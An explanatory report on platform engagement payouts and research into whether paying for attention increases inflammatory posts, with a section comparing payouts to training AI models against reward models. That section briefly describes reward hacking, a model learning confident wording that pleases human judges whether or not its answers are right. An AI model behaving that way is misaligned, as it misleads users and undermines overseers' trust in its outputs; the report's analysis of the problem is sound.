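# Engagement payouts and inflammatory content: what paying for attention teaches people and AI systems

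## What is an engagement payout, and how does it train the people it pays?

An engagement payout is money that a social media platform pays a poster in proportion to the engagement their posts receive, measured in views, clicks, replies, likes, shares and watch time. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all run payout programmes. Facebook paid posters nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, according to *Creator Fast Track* (2026), an announcement from its parent company, Meta. YouTube's programme has over 3 million people in it.

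Critics worry that such payments teach people to post inflammatory content, which provokes anger or hostility, often towards a group. When the provocation is deliberate, the content is usually called "rage bait", Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2025. Angèle Christin, a communication scholar who has interviewed people who post for a living, says in Stanford University's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait* that it is particularly common among those who get most of their income from platform payments. Christin argues that it hardly matters to them whether the engagement is positive or negative. Critics now worry about AI too, because some operators use it to produce posts in bulk for the payouts and some developers train models on clicks, likes or votes.

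Three separate claims are often treated as one: that provocation draws engagement, that paying for engagement produces more provocation, and that an AI model rewarded for engagement learns to provoke. Any one of them could be true while another is false. For instance, readers might click on angry posts even if payment never changed what anyone posted.

### Where the money comes from and what earns it

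YouTube, which publishes the most detail about its payouts, pays posters 55% of the net revenue from ads on the pages where people watch their ordinary videos. Ads on Shorts, its brief videos, run between videos and belong to no single one, so YouTube pools the month's ad revenue from the Shorts feed and takes out a part for music licensing. It allocates the rest among posters by their share of the views in each country, and pays each poster 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's own example, ads in one country bring in £100,000 and music licensing takes £10,000. A poster with 1 million of the country's 100 million views is allocated 1% of the remaining £90,000, which is £900, and receives 45% of that, which is £405, or about 40p per thousand views. Once the month's ads have run, the pool is fixed, so a larger share for one poster leaves less for the others.

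YouTube also pays creators from subscription revenue. It sets aside 30% of the net revenue from Premium and 60% from the more limited Premium Lite, allocates that money by subscribers' watch time and views, and then applies the same 55% and 45% shares.

Meta discloses less about how it pays. In 2022 it began sharing ad revenue with people who made reels (short videos) for Facebook, but Fortune (2023) reported a test that paid them according to how the reels performed, regardless of what the ads around them earned. The present programme, Facebook Content Monetization, also pays by performance. It replaces three older schemes, as Fortune (2025) reported, and covers photos and text posts as well as video. Posters can see their approximate earnings per thousand paid views, but Meta does not disclose how it weighs signals or calculates an individual payment, as the communications scholar Toija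 Cinque notes in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026). Meta also runs Creator Fast Track, which is not an engagement payout because it guarantees newcomers with a large following elsewhere $1,000 or $3,000 a month for three months if they post eligible reels.

X replaced Creator Revenue Sharing with its current scheme, the Original Content Rewards Program, in September 2026. Only views by X's paying subscribers count, though X does not state whether the money comes from subscriptions, advertising or elsewhere. According to Cinque, TikTok's formula includes watch time, completion, search traffic, engagement, the viewer's location and advertising value.

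The table below compares the conditions for joining and the views that earn money. The TikTok entry requirements come from The Daily Dot. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about low-quality AI content, gives the same threshold for views as of August 2026.

| Programme | Main conditions for joining | What counts as a paid view |
|---|---|---|
| X, Original Content Rewards | Age 18; a paid subscription; 500 verified followers; 500,000 views in the home feed by verified users in 90 days; approval by X | A paying subscriber sees at least half of the post in the home feed; X counts each account once per post |
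| Facebook (2026), Content Monetization | Invitation | A view of at least five seconds, excluding repeats, on a post that meets Meta's payment policies |
| TikTok, Creator Rewards | Age 18; 10,000 followers; 100,000 views in 30 days | A qualified view in the For You feed, on an original video of at least one minute, after the first 1,000 such views |
| YouTube, Partner Program | 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days; review of the channel | For Shorts, an "engaged view", which YouTube records when a viewer chooses to keep watching; for ordinary videos, pay follows ad revenue |

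Except on Facebook, where Meta publishes no criteria for an invitation, people must draw a lot of engagement before they earn anything, so the incentive starts well before the first payment. YouTube will strengthen this incentive in February 2027. New applicants for ad revenue will then need 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views, and every poster will need 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days to earn from Shorts in a given month. Somebody with 9 million views will have far more to gain from the next million than from any earlier million.

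All four companies filter what they pay for. X excludes posts that carry a helpful Community Note (a correction that readers write and rate) and posts created or published by automated means. But a view counts the same whether the reader is furious or delighted. The companies rely on separate content policies to keep money away from hateful or misleading posts.

### Reach and money are separate signals

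A post earns money only if people see it, and much of its reach depends on the ranking algorithm, the program that selects which posts each user sees and in what order. The payout rule sets how much money a view earns. A poster's earnings are roughly the number of paid views multiplied by the rate per view, so the signals from ranking and payment act together and are easy to confuse.

Facebook tells posters that reactions, comments and shares "can help boost your distribution", which leads to more views and so to more earnings. By this account, an angry comment earns the poster money only by bringing the post more views. A platform that pays a flat rate per view can therefore still pay more for provocative posts, if its ranking algorithm shows them to more people.

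Either signal can also act alone. A campaigner outside any payout programme still gains an audience when a post spreads because it angers people, so provocative posts could thrive even on a platform that paid nobody. A platform can also leave a post up but withhold the money. YouTube's advertiser-friendly rules, for example, can limit earnings from hateful or demeaning videos without removing them. Cinque treats permission to stay on the platform, wide circulation and payment as separate matters, and warns that companies may not enforce their rules for each consistently. Cinque was writing after ABC News Verify, an Australian fact-checking team, found that Facebook had monetised accounts described as having white nationalist, neo-Nazi or anti-vaccine links. Some of those accounts' posts appeared to conflict with Meta's payment policies.

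A researcher who finds that paid posters are angrier than unpaid ones still has to show that the money, rather than the reach that came with it, made them angrier.

### A worked example

A reward signal is a score that payment pushes a person to raise, or that training pushes a model to raise. A payout can act as a reward signal. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the posts on a platform are provocative, and that a provocative post earns on average twice as much as any other. After each round of payments, posters shift their output in proportion to what each kind of post earned. Provocative posts bring in about 18% of the money in the first round, so they make up about 18% of the posts in the second, and their share keeps growing in later rounds.

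The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the ratio of provocative posts to all others. The odds start at 1/9, and every round multiplies them by the pay ratio *r*, the average earnings of a provocative post divided by those of any other post. After *n* rounds:

odds = (1/9) × *r*ⁿ

If provocation earns twice as much (*r* = 2), the odds reach 32/9 after five rounds, which makes the provocative share 32/41, or 78%. If it earns only 10% more (*r* = 1.1), the share after five rounds is 15%. If it earns 10% less, the share shrinks.

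| Round | Provocation earns twice as much | Provocation earns 10% more | Provocation earns 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 11% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 47% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 64% | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 78% | 15% | 6% |

Provocative posts become the majority in the fourth round if they earn double, but take 24 rounds if they earn 10% extra. The outcome therefore depends on how large the pay gap is after enforcement, which is an empirical question. If provocative posts drew twice the views but the platform withheld payment from half of them, *r* would be 1 and their share would not change.

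The example assumes that provocative posts earn more, that posters notice this, and that they care mainly about money. It also keeps the pay gap constant, although an audience might tire of provocation as it became common.

There is some reason to think that posters notice. Facebook gives them a dashboard that shows their earnings rate and lists, in twelve categories, why particular views did not earn money. Facebook also advises them to watch which posts perform well so that they can "create more of what they love", which is roughly the updating rule in the example. But Christin's interviewees complained that their income was unstable and that it was hard to work out what "the algorithm" rewards. A poster whose earnings swing widely from week to week could easily miss a 10% advantage but would probably notice a doubling.

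How much people care about the money surely varies. Li and Banks suggest that people may produce content they would despise in their own feeds if they expect it to pay, and that those whose income depends on visibility may not be able to afford to refuse. Their study of Reddit discussions did not test this argument about incentives. The argument also applies less to the many people who post for friends, for a cause or for fun.

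### Three routes to the same result

The share of provocative posts can rise in three ways, and only the first requires anybody to learn to provoke. Existing posters may change what they write, as in the example. New posters may join because they see that provocation earns well, and people who write milder posts may leave because they earn too little. All three can happen at once.

New participants could matter a good deal because these programmes grow quickly. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* cites an analysis by Rest of World, which found that Facebook was paying about 2.7 million people through the programme at first and 12 million a little over a year later. More than three quarters of the 12 million were therefore new to the programme. Some of them had presumably been posting on Facebook for years, possibly under one of the schemes that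 the programme replaced, so the figure does not show how many people started posting for the money.

Christin describes this kind of turnover among people who make viral posts. After a while they look for other income to add to their platform payments, and by then new people have replaced them with equally outrageous posts. The amount of provocation may therefore stay the same even as individuals tire of it. Researchers who followed the same posters before and after they started to earn would miss this, and researchers who measured only the tone of a whole platform could not tell whether any individual had changed.

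### The parallel with training a model

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants. A platform may want posts that are worth people's time, but it cannot measure worth across billions of views, so it pays for the views. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Views might track quality fairly well until people can earn money from them. Then some people find ways to get views that add nothing for the reader, and views become a worse guide to quality. The platforms' rules show that this happens. X forbids posters in its programme from repeatedly asking for likes and replies, and Facebook warns against "watch till the end" prompts that lead to nothing worthwhile.

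Developers of AI models have a similar problem. They want good answers but cannot ask people to judge every answer a model produces in training. Many therefore build a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give. They collect human judgements on a sample of answers, often by asking which of two is better, then train the reward model on those judgements and use it to score answers in bulk.

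Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on selected examples or rewards. When developers fine-tune a model against a reward model, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways its designers did not want. For example, a model might learn to use confident wording that pleases its human judges, whether or not the answer is right.

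A round of payments thus corresponds to a step of training, and the poster's habits correspond to the model's internal numbers. The mathematics is also similar. In a common form of fine-tuning, developers reward high scores and penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and every answer of the same kind earns the same reward. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the starting odds of the better-rewarded kind by *e*^(Δ/β), where Δ is the gap in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If Δ/β is about 3.5, odds of 1/9 become 32/9, the same change as five rounds of double pay. The odds change little if the gap is small or the penalty is heavy.

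The parallel between paying posters and training models is limited because posters also care about their reputation, their beliefs and the company they keep, and they can ignore the dashboard, refuse to join or quit. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal numbers directly, without a step where the model can accept or refuse. People can also learn faster in one respect, because a poster can copy a stranger's successful provocation after seeing it once, while a model that learns only from rewards on its own output must first produce a provocative answer before training can reinforce it. How strongly payouts change what people post is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the same reward would change a model.

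## Does provocative content draw more engagement?

Hostile political posts tend to draw more attention than mild ones, but the effects found in experiments are modest and vary by platform and kind of engagement. Readers may reply to a post they would not like or share, and they may spend time on posts they say they do not want to see.

### Attacks on the other side

Much of the evidence comes from studies that compare the content of large numbers of posts with how people responded to them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million posts by politicians and news outlets on Facebook and Twitter (now X). People shared posts about the poster's political opponents (the out-group) more than posts about the poster's own side. The increase in shares associated with out-group references was 4.8 times as large as the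 increase associated with negative language in general. The pattern was stronger for politicians than for news outlets. However, a post can mention opponents without attacking them, so this is only a rough measure of hostility.

Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025) studied 51,680 political TikTok videos in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* and found that toxic and partisan videos consistently attracted more engagement. Videos about immigration and election fraud were highly toxic and drew a lot of attention.

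Even mild provocation seems to draw more engagement. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, examined 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed the senator's opponents received more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively.

*Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) covers posts by partisan accounts around two events of July 2024, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the out-group was usually the best predictor of engagement for both parties, but solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive right after these events.

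All these findings are correlations, and something other than tone could explain them. Immigration may attract both insults and attention because people care about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that many such studies do not control for whom people follow, so emotional posts may do well because people chose to follow emotional accounts. They add that attempts to replicate the link between emotion and engagement have produced mixed results. A ranking algorithm may also have shown the hostile posts to more people, so more people could share them.

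### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, avoided these problems with a randomized experiment. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, who installed a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension started hiding toxic text from 391 randomly chosen participants without notice, and it continued for six weeks. The platforms' ranking algorithms could not detect this, and the toxicity of the posts they served did not change in response.

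The extension used a text classifier to give each passage a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The score estimates what fraction of human raters would call the passage toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The paper gives the threshold for hiding as 0.3, though Jiménez-Durán's 2025 summary for the website ProMarket gives it as 0.2. The extension hid 6.6% of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

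The table shows how behaviour changed, as a percentage of the average for each measure. "Weak evidence" marks results that are significant only at the 10% level.

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | No clear change | −7% |
| Posts and comments loaded, including hidden ones | −23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Advertisements loaded | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | Not measured |
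| Opening the comments under a post | −24% | −13% | Not measured |
| Likes, other reactions, posts and reposts | −10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | Increase (weak evidence) |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

The losses were largest on Facebook, where the 9% drop in active time amounted to only 1.3 minutes a day. The estimated loss of advertising revenue on Facebook and Twitter totaled about $440 over the six weeks. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so a platform that removes toxic posts may lose some attention to its competitors. Engagement fell more among people who had seen a lot of toxic posts before the study began hiding them.

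The statistical support is weaker under a stricter test that accounts for the similarity in a person's behaviour from day to day. The fall in engagement across all three platforms is then significant only at the 10% level, although the result for Facebook alone is still significant at 5%. The effect on people's own writing is better supported under this test, on both Facebook and Twitter. Some hostility therefore seems to spread without any payment, because people pick up the tone of what they read.

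Removing any posts from a feed tuned for engagement might reduce engagement, whether or not the posts are toxic. To check this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity in a separate survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%, although they knew they would earn nothing by doing so. The researchers think toxic posts make people curious.

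Toxicity is an imperfect measure of rage bait, because the classifier can give too much weight to swearing and a politely worded post can still infuriate people. The classifier does catch some insults that contain no rude words, such as "Women are not as smart as men," which scored 0.63.

### Re-ranking whole feeds

If provocative content keeps people on a platform, they should spend less time there when their feed is more constructive. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale, using a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same while also demoting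 insults and moral outrage. The other three added posts that challenge political stereotypes, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or news from credible outlets.

On average, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. On X, only the ranking designed to interest both parties reduced active time. Only one of the five alternatives demoted hostile posts directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of provocative content. But it does show that a platform's normal ranking doesn't always keep people active longest. The result for X also fits the earlier experiment, in which hiding toxic posts did not clearly reduce time on Twitter.

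Other experiments on the same platform had broadly similar results. Milli and colleagues cite one in which demoting posts hostile to the other party did not reduce liking or sharing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues switched users between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026), and Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as mixed.

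Browser extensions do not work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, so these experiments changed only part of what participants saw. They also changed the feeds of only a few thousand readers, which gave posters no reason to write differently. A platform that re-ranked everyone's feed might see larger effects.

### What people say they want

Time spent and clicks do not show whether people are glad to have seen a post. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, as opposed to what they click on. Milli and colleagues compared the two among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each participant, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about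 each, including how angry its author was, whether it attacked a political out-group, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The participants had chosen which accounts to follow, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm added to those choices. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological timelines differed between users). Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75. The selected tweets were also more hostile to the out-group, by 0.24 standard deviations, and they made readers angrier and left them feeling slightly worse about their opponents. They also made readers a little happier, which suggests that the algorithm favoured emotion in general, not only anger.

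An earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the differences as percentages. Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% contained hostility to the out-group. In the chronological timeline, the figures were 52% and 38%. The algorithm clearly increased the share of angry tweets, but even without it, more than half of the political tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow expressed anger.

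Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site, so the timeline that kept people there longer also showed them political tweets they wanted less.

This evidence has some gaps. The researchers did not record which tweets participants liked or replied to, so the link to engagement rests on the algorithm's design, which ranked tweets by the responses it predicted. The sample was young and, as Milli and colleagues report in their supplement, 77% left-leaning. Each timeline was a snapshot, which cannot show how a user's feed changes over months.

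The researchers then built an alternative timeline for each participant from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the participant's opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the participant's opponents stayed about as common as before, which suggests that many people object to hostility mainly when it is aimed at their own side.

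That drawback may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, so participants had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline was much less hostile and did not show readers more of their own side.

In surveys of 856 people, the public if anything preferred senators' constructive tweets to their dismissive ones. The study of these tweets offers two explanations for why the dismissive ones still get more engagement. First, the people who often react to politicians' tweets are an unrepresentative minority who prefer dismissive tweets. Second, the quieter majority said they would also reward dismissive tweets more, despite disapproving of them.

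This evidence doesn't show that people would be better off without hostile posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked their survey participants how much money they would want to read similar posts in future. People appeared to want more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, but profanity made no difference, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested slightly worsened people's reported experience of the platforms, although the ranking that demoted toxic posts had no significant effect on it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that filtering out toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. They suggest loneliness as one possible reason.

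### Replies, likes, shares and time

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) analysed replies separately from likes and reposts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model then labelled the values that posts in their feeds expressed. The researchers compared each person's values with those in a set of posts using a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite priorities) to 1 (identical priorities).

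Posts from accounts people followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For posts X's algorithm promoted from those accounts, the correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favour values that mattered less to the user. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

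Likes and reposts cannot easily explain this, because people gave them to posts that matched their values. Replies were different:

| Engagement by participants | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded. But in code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm counts the replies as interest and shows people more such posts.

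The researchers accept that this explanation still needs a causal test. They also had few replies to analyze, since only 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they recorded from 149 people were replies, or about 65. The correlations for replies are so close to zero that replies look unrelated to people's values rather than opposed to them. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), a summary of the study, goes too far when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since they were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with. The researchers also didn't measure outrage. The values that the algorithm promoted most were obedience to rules, the security of society, and tradition, and a post can express any of these without provoking anyone.

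Some support for the feedback loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to 404 Media's report, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that the algorithm no longer favours replies as it once did. He agreed that the prediction of replies had been the largest reason people saw rage bait. X had recently given that prediction 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier said reduced rage bait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, this is better evidence for the loop than the correlations, because X changed the ranking and saw the result. The size of the effect would depend on how X defined rage bait.

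Counting likes and shares instead would not stop a platform from rewarding provocation. The senators' dismissive tweets won more of both, and Rathje and colleagues found their pattern in shares. The type of engagement seems to depend on whether readers share the poster's anger or are angry at the poster. In the survey reported in *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, people angered by a tweet said they were less likely to like it, but their anger had no clear link with sharing or replying. A senator's attack on the other party could therefore collect likes and shares from supporters and replies from opponents. Such a tweet would probably have reached many people on Twitter in early 2023. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the algorithm's promotion of a tweet varied more with its rates of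 likes and replies than with its rates of retweets and quotes.

Other people can see likes, shares and replies, and may take a like as an endorsement, but they can't see a reader open the comments or keep scrolling. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, Twitter users opened the comments less often but showed no clear change in their likes and posts. On Facebook, the evidence that reactions fell was weaker than the evidence that time spent fell. Payouts that count views or watch time reward this private attention.

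## Does paying for engagement make people post more provocative content?

Paying for engagement probably leads some people to post more provocative content, but few studies have tested this directly. The closest test was on a Japanese website that paid in coupons, and the study tracked the effect for only about two weeks. Research on other schemes suggests that payment mainly leads people to post more of everything, or more of whatever the scheme explicitly rewards.

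Likes and shares can reward provocation too, so a study of payouts has to show that money adds something to them.

### Learning from likes

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether people express more moral outrage after others reward them for it. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people who had tweeted about one of two public controversies, and trained a text classifier to identify tweets that expressed outrage. If the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled on one day, the person typically expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted.

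The effect was weaker for people with a longer history on Twitter, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker for people whose networks held more extreme political views. These people expressed more outrage to begin with, which the researchers suggest they had learned from the tweets in their networks.

A rise of 2–3% is small, and likes may not have caused it. The researchers ruled out events that affected everyone on a given day as the cause, but a scandal that mattered to only some users could still have produced both angry tweets and extra likes for several days.

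They tested for a causal effect in two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, each with 120 politically liberal participants. Each participant first scrolled through a feed that was either mostly outraged or entirely neutral. Participants then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to repost, and saw how many likes each choice received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets received more likes on average. The odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with every choice among participants who had seen the neutral feed, and by 4%, from a higher starting point, among those who had seen the outraged feed.

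In the second experiment, participants who had seen the neutral feed received more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them, slightly faster than the other group learned to choose tweets expressing outrage. So people seem to repeat what earns likes, whether or not it is provocative.

However, the experiments do not separate the effect of likes from the effect of money. Every participant could earn a bonus that depended on their total likes, much like a small engagement payout, so they might have learned less from likes alone.

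Research on hateful posts gives conflicting results. Jiang, Luceri and colleagues (2023), in *Social Approval and Network Homophily as Motivators of Online Toxicity*, found that receiving likes, retweets and replies was clearly linked to becoming more toxic afterwards. But Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, analysed 110 million posts from the social network Parler and found that upvotes on a hateful post did not predict how much hate speech the person posted next.

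In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) even found the opposite on Gab, a site where hate is welcome. Posters became less toxic in the short term after receiving likes, and more hateful over the next three months after receiving dislikes. One of the researchers, Joseph Walther, had proposed the theory that approval drives online hate. People on sites like Gab and Parler may have settled habits and little left to learn from likes, which would fit the weaker effect that Brady and colleagues found in extreme networks.

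### Tokens, then coupons

Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, studied one of Japan's largest question-and-answer sites, which introduced visible approval first and payment later. In June 2018, the site began to give every user 39 tokens a week to award to posts they valued. It displayed the tokens under each post, whereas before, readers couldn't see what others thought of a post. In September, the site let users exchange the tokens they had received for coupons from private companies, a possibility it had not mentioned when it launched the tokens. Each token was worth about 7 yen, or 6 US cents.

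To measure toxicity, Goto and Tsuru trained a language model that represents each post as a list of numbers based on its words. They averaged the lists for answers that moderators had deleted as abusive or otherwise unethical. A post's toxicity score is how similar its list is to that average.

Both changes applied to everyone at once, so there was no untouched group for comparison. Goto and Tsuru instead compared users who seemed to want public approval with users who seemed to care less about it. They counted people as approval-seekers if they had a public profile on another social network, which they identified from a link or a matching username. About 59% of users qualified. The estimated effect of each change is then:

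effect = (change in toxicity among approval-seekers) − (change in toxicity among other users)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as an upsetting news story, cancels out. The two groups' toxicity followed similar paths in the days before each change, and the method assumes this would have continued if the site had changed nothing.

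Tokens might also have encouraged people to ask more provocative questions, which would attract nastier answers. Goto and Tsuru therefore compared earlier and later answers to the same question. The site closes every question after 15 days, so they could use only questions that users had posted before a change and that were still open after it.

Toxicity among approval-seekers rose by 0.22 standard deviations relative to other users after the site introduced tokens, and by 0.49 after it introduced coupons. The table shows how the results differed between groups and situations. Every figure is the change among approval-seekers relative to other users, and "weak evidence" again means significant only at the 10% level.

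| Measure | After tokens | After coupons |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, all users | +0.22 | +0.49 |
| Toxicity, users with no deleted posts whose language resembled that of rule-breakers | +0.11 | +1.28 |
| Toxicity, other users with no deleted posts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Toxicity, users with deleted posts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chance that moderators deleted an answer | +1.0 percentage point | +1.5 percentage points (weak evidence) |
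| Tokens received from toxic users | More | More |
| Tokens received in total | Fewer | Fewer |

Moderators had deleted about 3% of answers before the first change, so an extra percentage point is a substantial increase. The people who became more toxic had followed the rules but already wrote somewhat like people who had broken them, while known offenders did not get worse.

### Toxic answers earned less

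After each change, approval-seekers received more tokens from toxic users, but fewer from everyone else and fewer overall. This result is easier to interpret for the coupons, because no tokens existed before the first change. The result means that toxicity rose in a group whose earnings were falling, whereas in the earlier worked example, posts that earn less become rarer. The Japanese users seem to have responded to something other than their earnings.

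Goto and Tsuru think users misread what the community approved of. The site's front page shows the latest posts and changes quickly, so what users see when they arrive depends largely on chance. Toxicity rose only in answers written while the front page showed a toxic post that had received tokens. A toxic post without tokens had no clear effect. Users may have mistaken a few people's approval for the whole site's. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people similarly overestimate how outraged others are online, which inflates their beliefs about how hostile the normal tone is.

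Most users of the Japanese site had little chance to learn from their own earnings. About 78% posted only one answer in the 30 days around each change, and 62% of posts received no tokens. Someone who posts daily and tracks their earnings on a dashboard would be more likely to notice that provocation was costing them money.

On a large social platform, though, provocative posts might not reduce people's earnings. Readers on the Japanese site gave tokens to show approval, so annoyed readers could withhold them, whereas Facebook and X pay for annoyed readers' views too. People who provoke for payouts there may be right that it pays, so the effect could be larger and last longer than on the Japanese site.

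### How much of the effect was due to money?

The rise after the coupons was more than twice as large as the rise after the tokens, but the difference does not isolate the effect of money. No group could earn coupons without also seeing tokens, and learning that the tokens were now worth something may have made users more attentive to them.

Each figure is also measured against the preceding 15 days, so 0.49 is not the combined effect of tokens and coupons. Just before the coupons arrived, the two groups had similar toxicity scores again. This suggests the 0.22 rise had faded in less than three months, and the coupons' effect may have faded too.

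More surprisingly, users without public profiles barely changed, although they could earn coupons just as easily. If people had become toxic simply to make money, some of these users should have too. Perhaps the coupons worked mainly by making approval feel more valuable to people who already wanted it. The sums were small. The most rewarded post on the site between 2017 and 2019 received 345 tokens, worth about 2,300 yen or $20, so people who depend on payouts for their income might respond differently.

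It is also unclear how many individuals changed their behaviour. Since most users appear only once in the data, the study largely compares different people before and after each change. Goto and Tsuru found no shift in the age, sex, residence or experience of those who answered, and the share of users logging in stayed stable. But harsher people may still have become more active. A possible sign of this is that the rise after the tokens arrived was smaller within each of the three groups in the table than across all users. That could happen if a larger share of the answers came from approval-seekers who were harsher to begin with.

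Having a public profile is a rough measure of wanting approval. The site encourages people to register with an existing social media account because it is convenient, so many users may share a username across sites for that reason alone. Goto and Tsuru found that users whose public profiles had been inactive for a year did not become more toxic, which suggests that actively seeking an audience matters more than having an account. Active users could still differ in other ways, such as being more used to the tone of Twitter.

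Goto presented the study at a conference in Sydney in August 2025. Goto and Tsuru call for others to repeat it on different platforms and in different cultures. This seems especially important because so much of the direct evidence comes from this one site.

### More posts of every kind

If a payout leads people to post more overall, it can increase the amount of provocative content without changing its share of posts. Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi (2023), in *Tokenization of social media engagements*, found signs of this in a survey experiment with 1,501 Americans. Participants saw 15 headlines about COVID-19 (five neutral, five strongly partisan but true, and five false) and said which they would consider sharing. Some first read about an imagined future in which platforms reward people for engagement with tokens they can spend or trade.

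On average, the prospect of earning tokens raised people's willingness to share neutral headlines by 16 percentage points, partisan headlines by 14 and false headlines by 6. Measured in percentage points, the scheme therefore did not favour partisan or false news over neutral news. Alizadeh and colleagues think people may simply have wanted more chances to earn.

Some versions of the scheme took tokens away from people who posted misinformation or hate speech. Willingness to share false headlines rose by about 9 points without this penalty and about 4 points with it. The smaller figure is uncertain, because it fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded participants who had failed a check on whether they understood the scenario. Telling participants exactly how the platform calculated rewards and penalties made no difference, so keeping the formula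 secret may not weaken the incentive much.

Nobody in this experiment earned or shared anything, and ticking a box has no consequences. False news also differs from rage bait, though the partisan headlines come closer to it.

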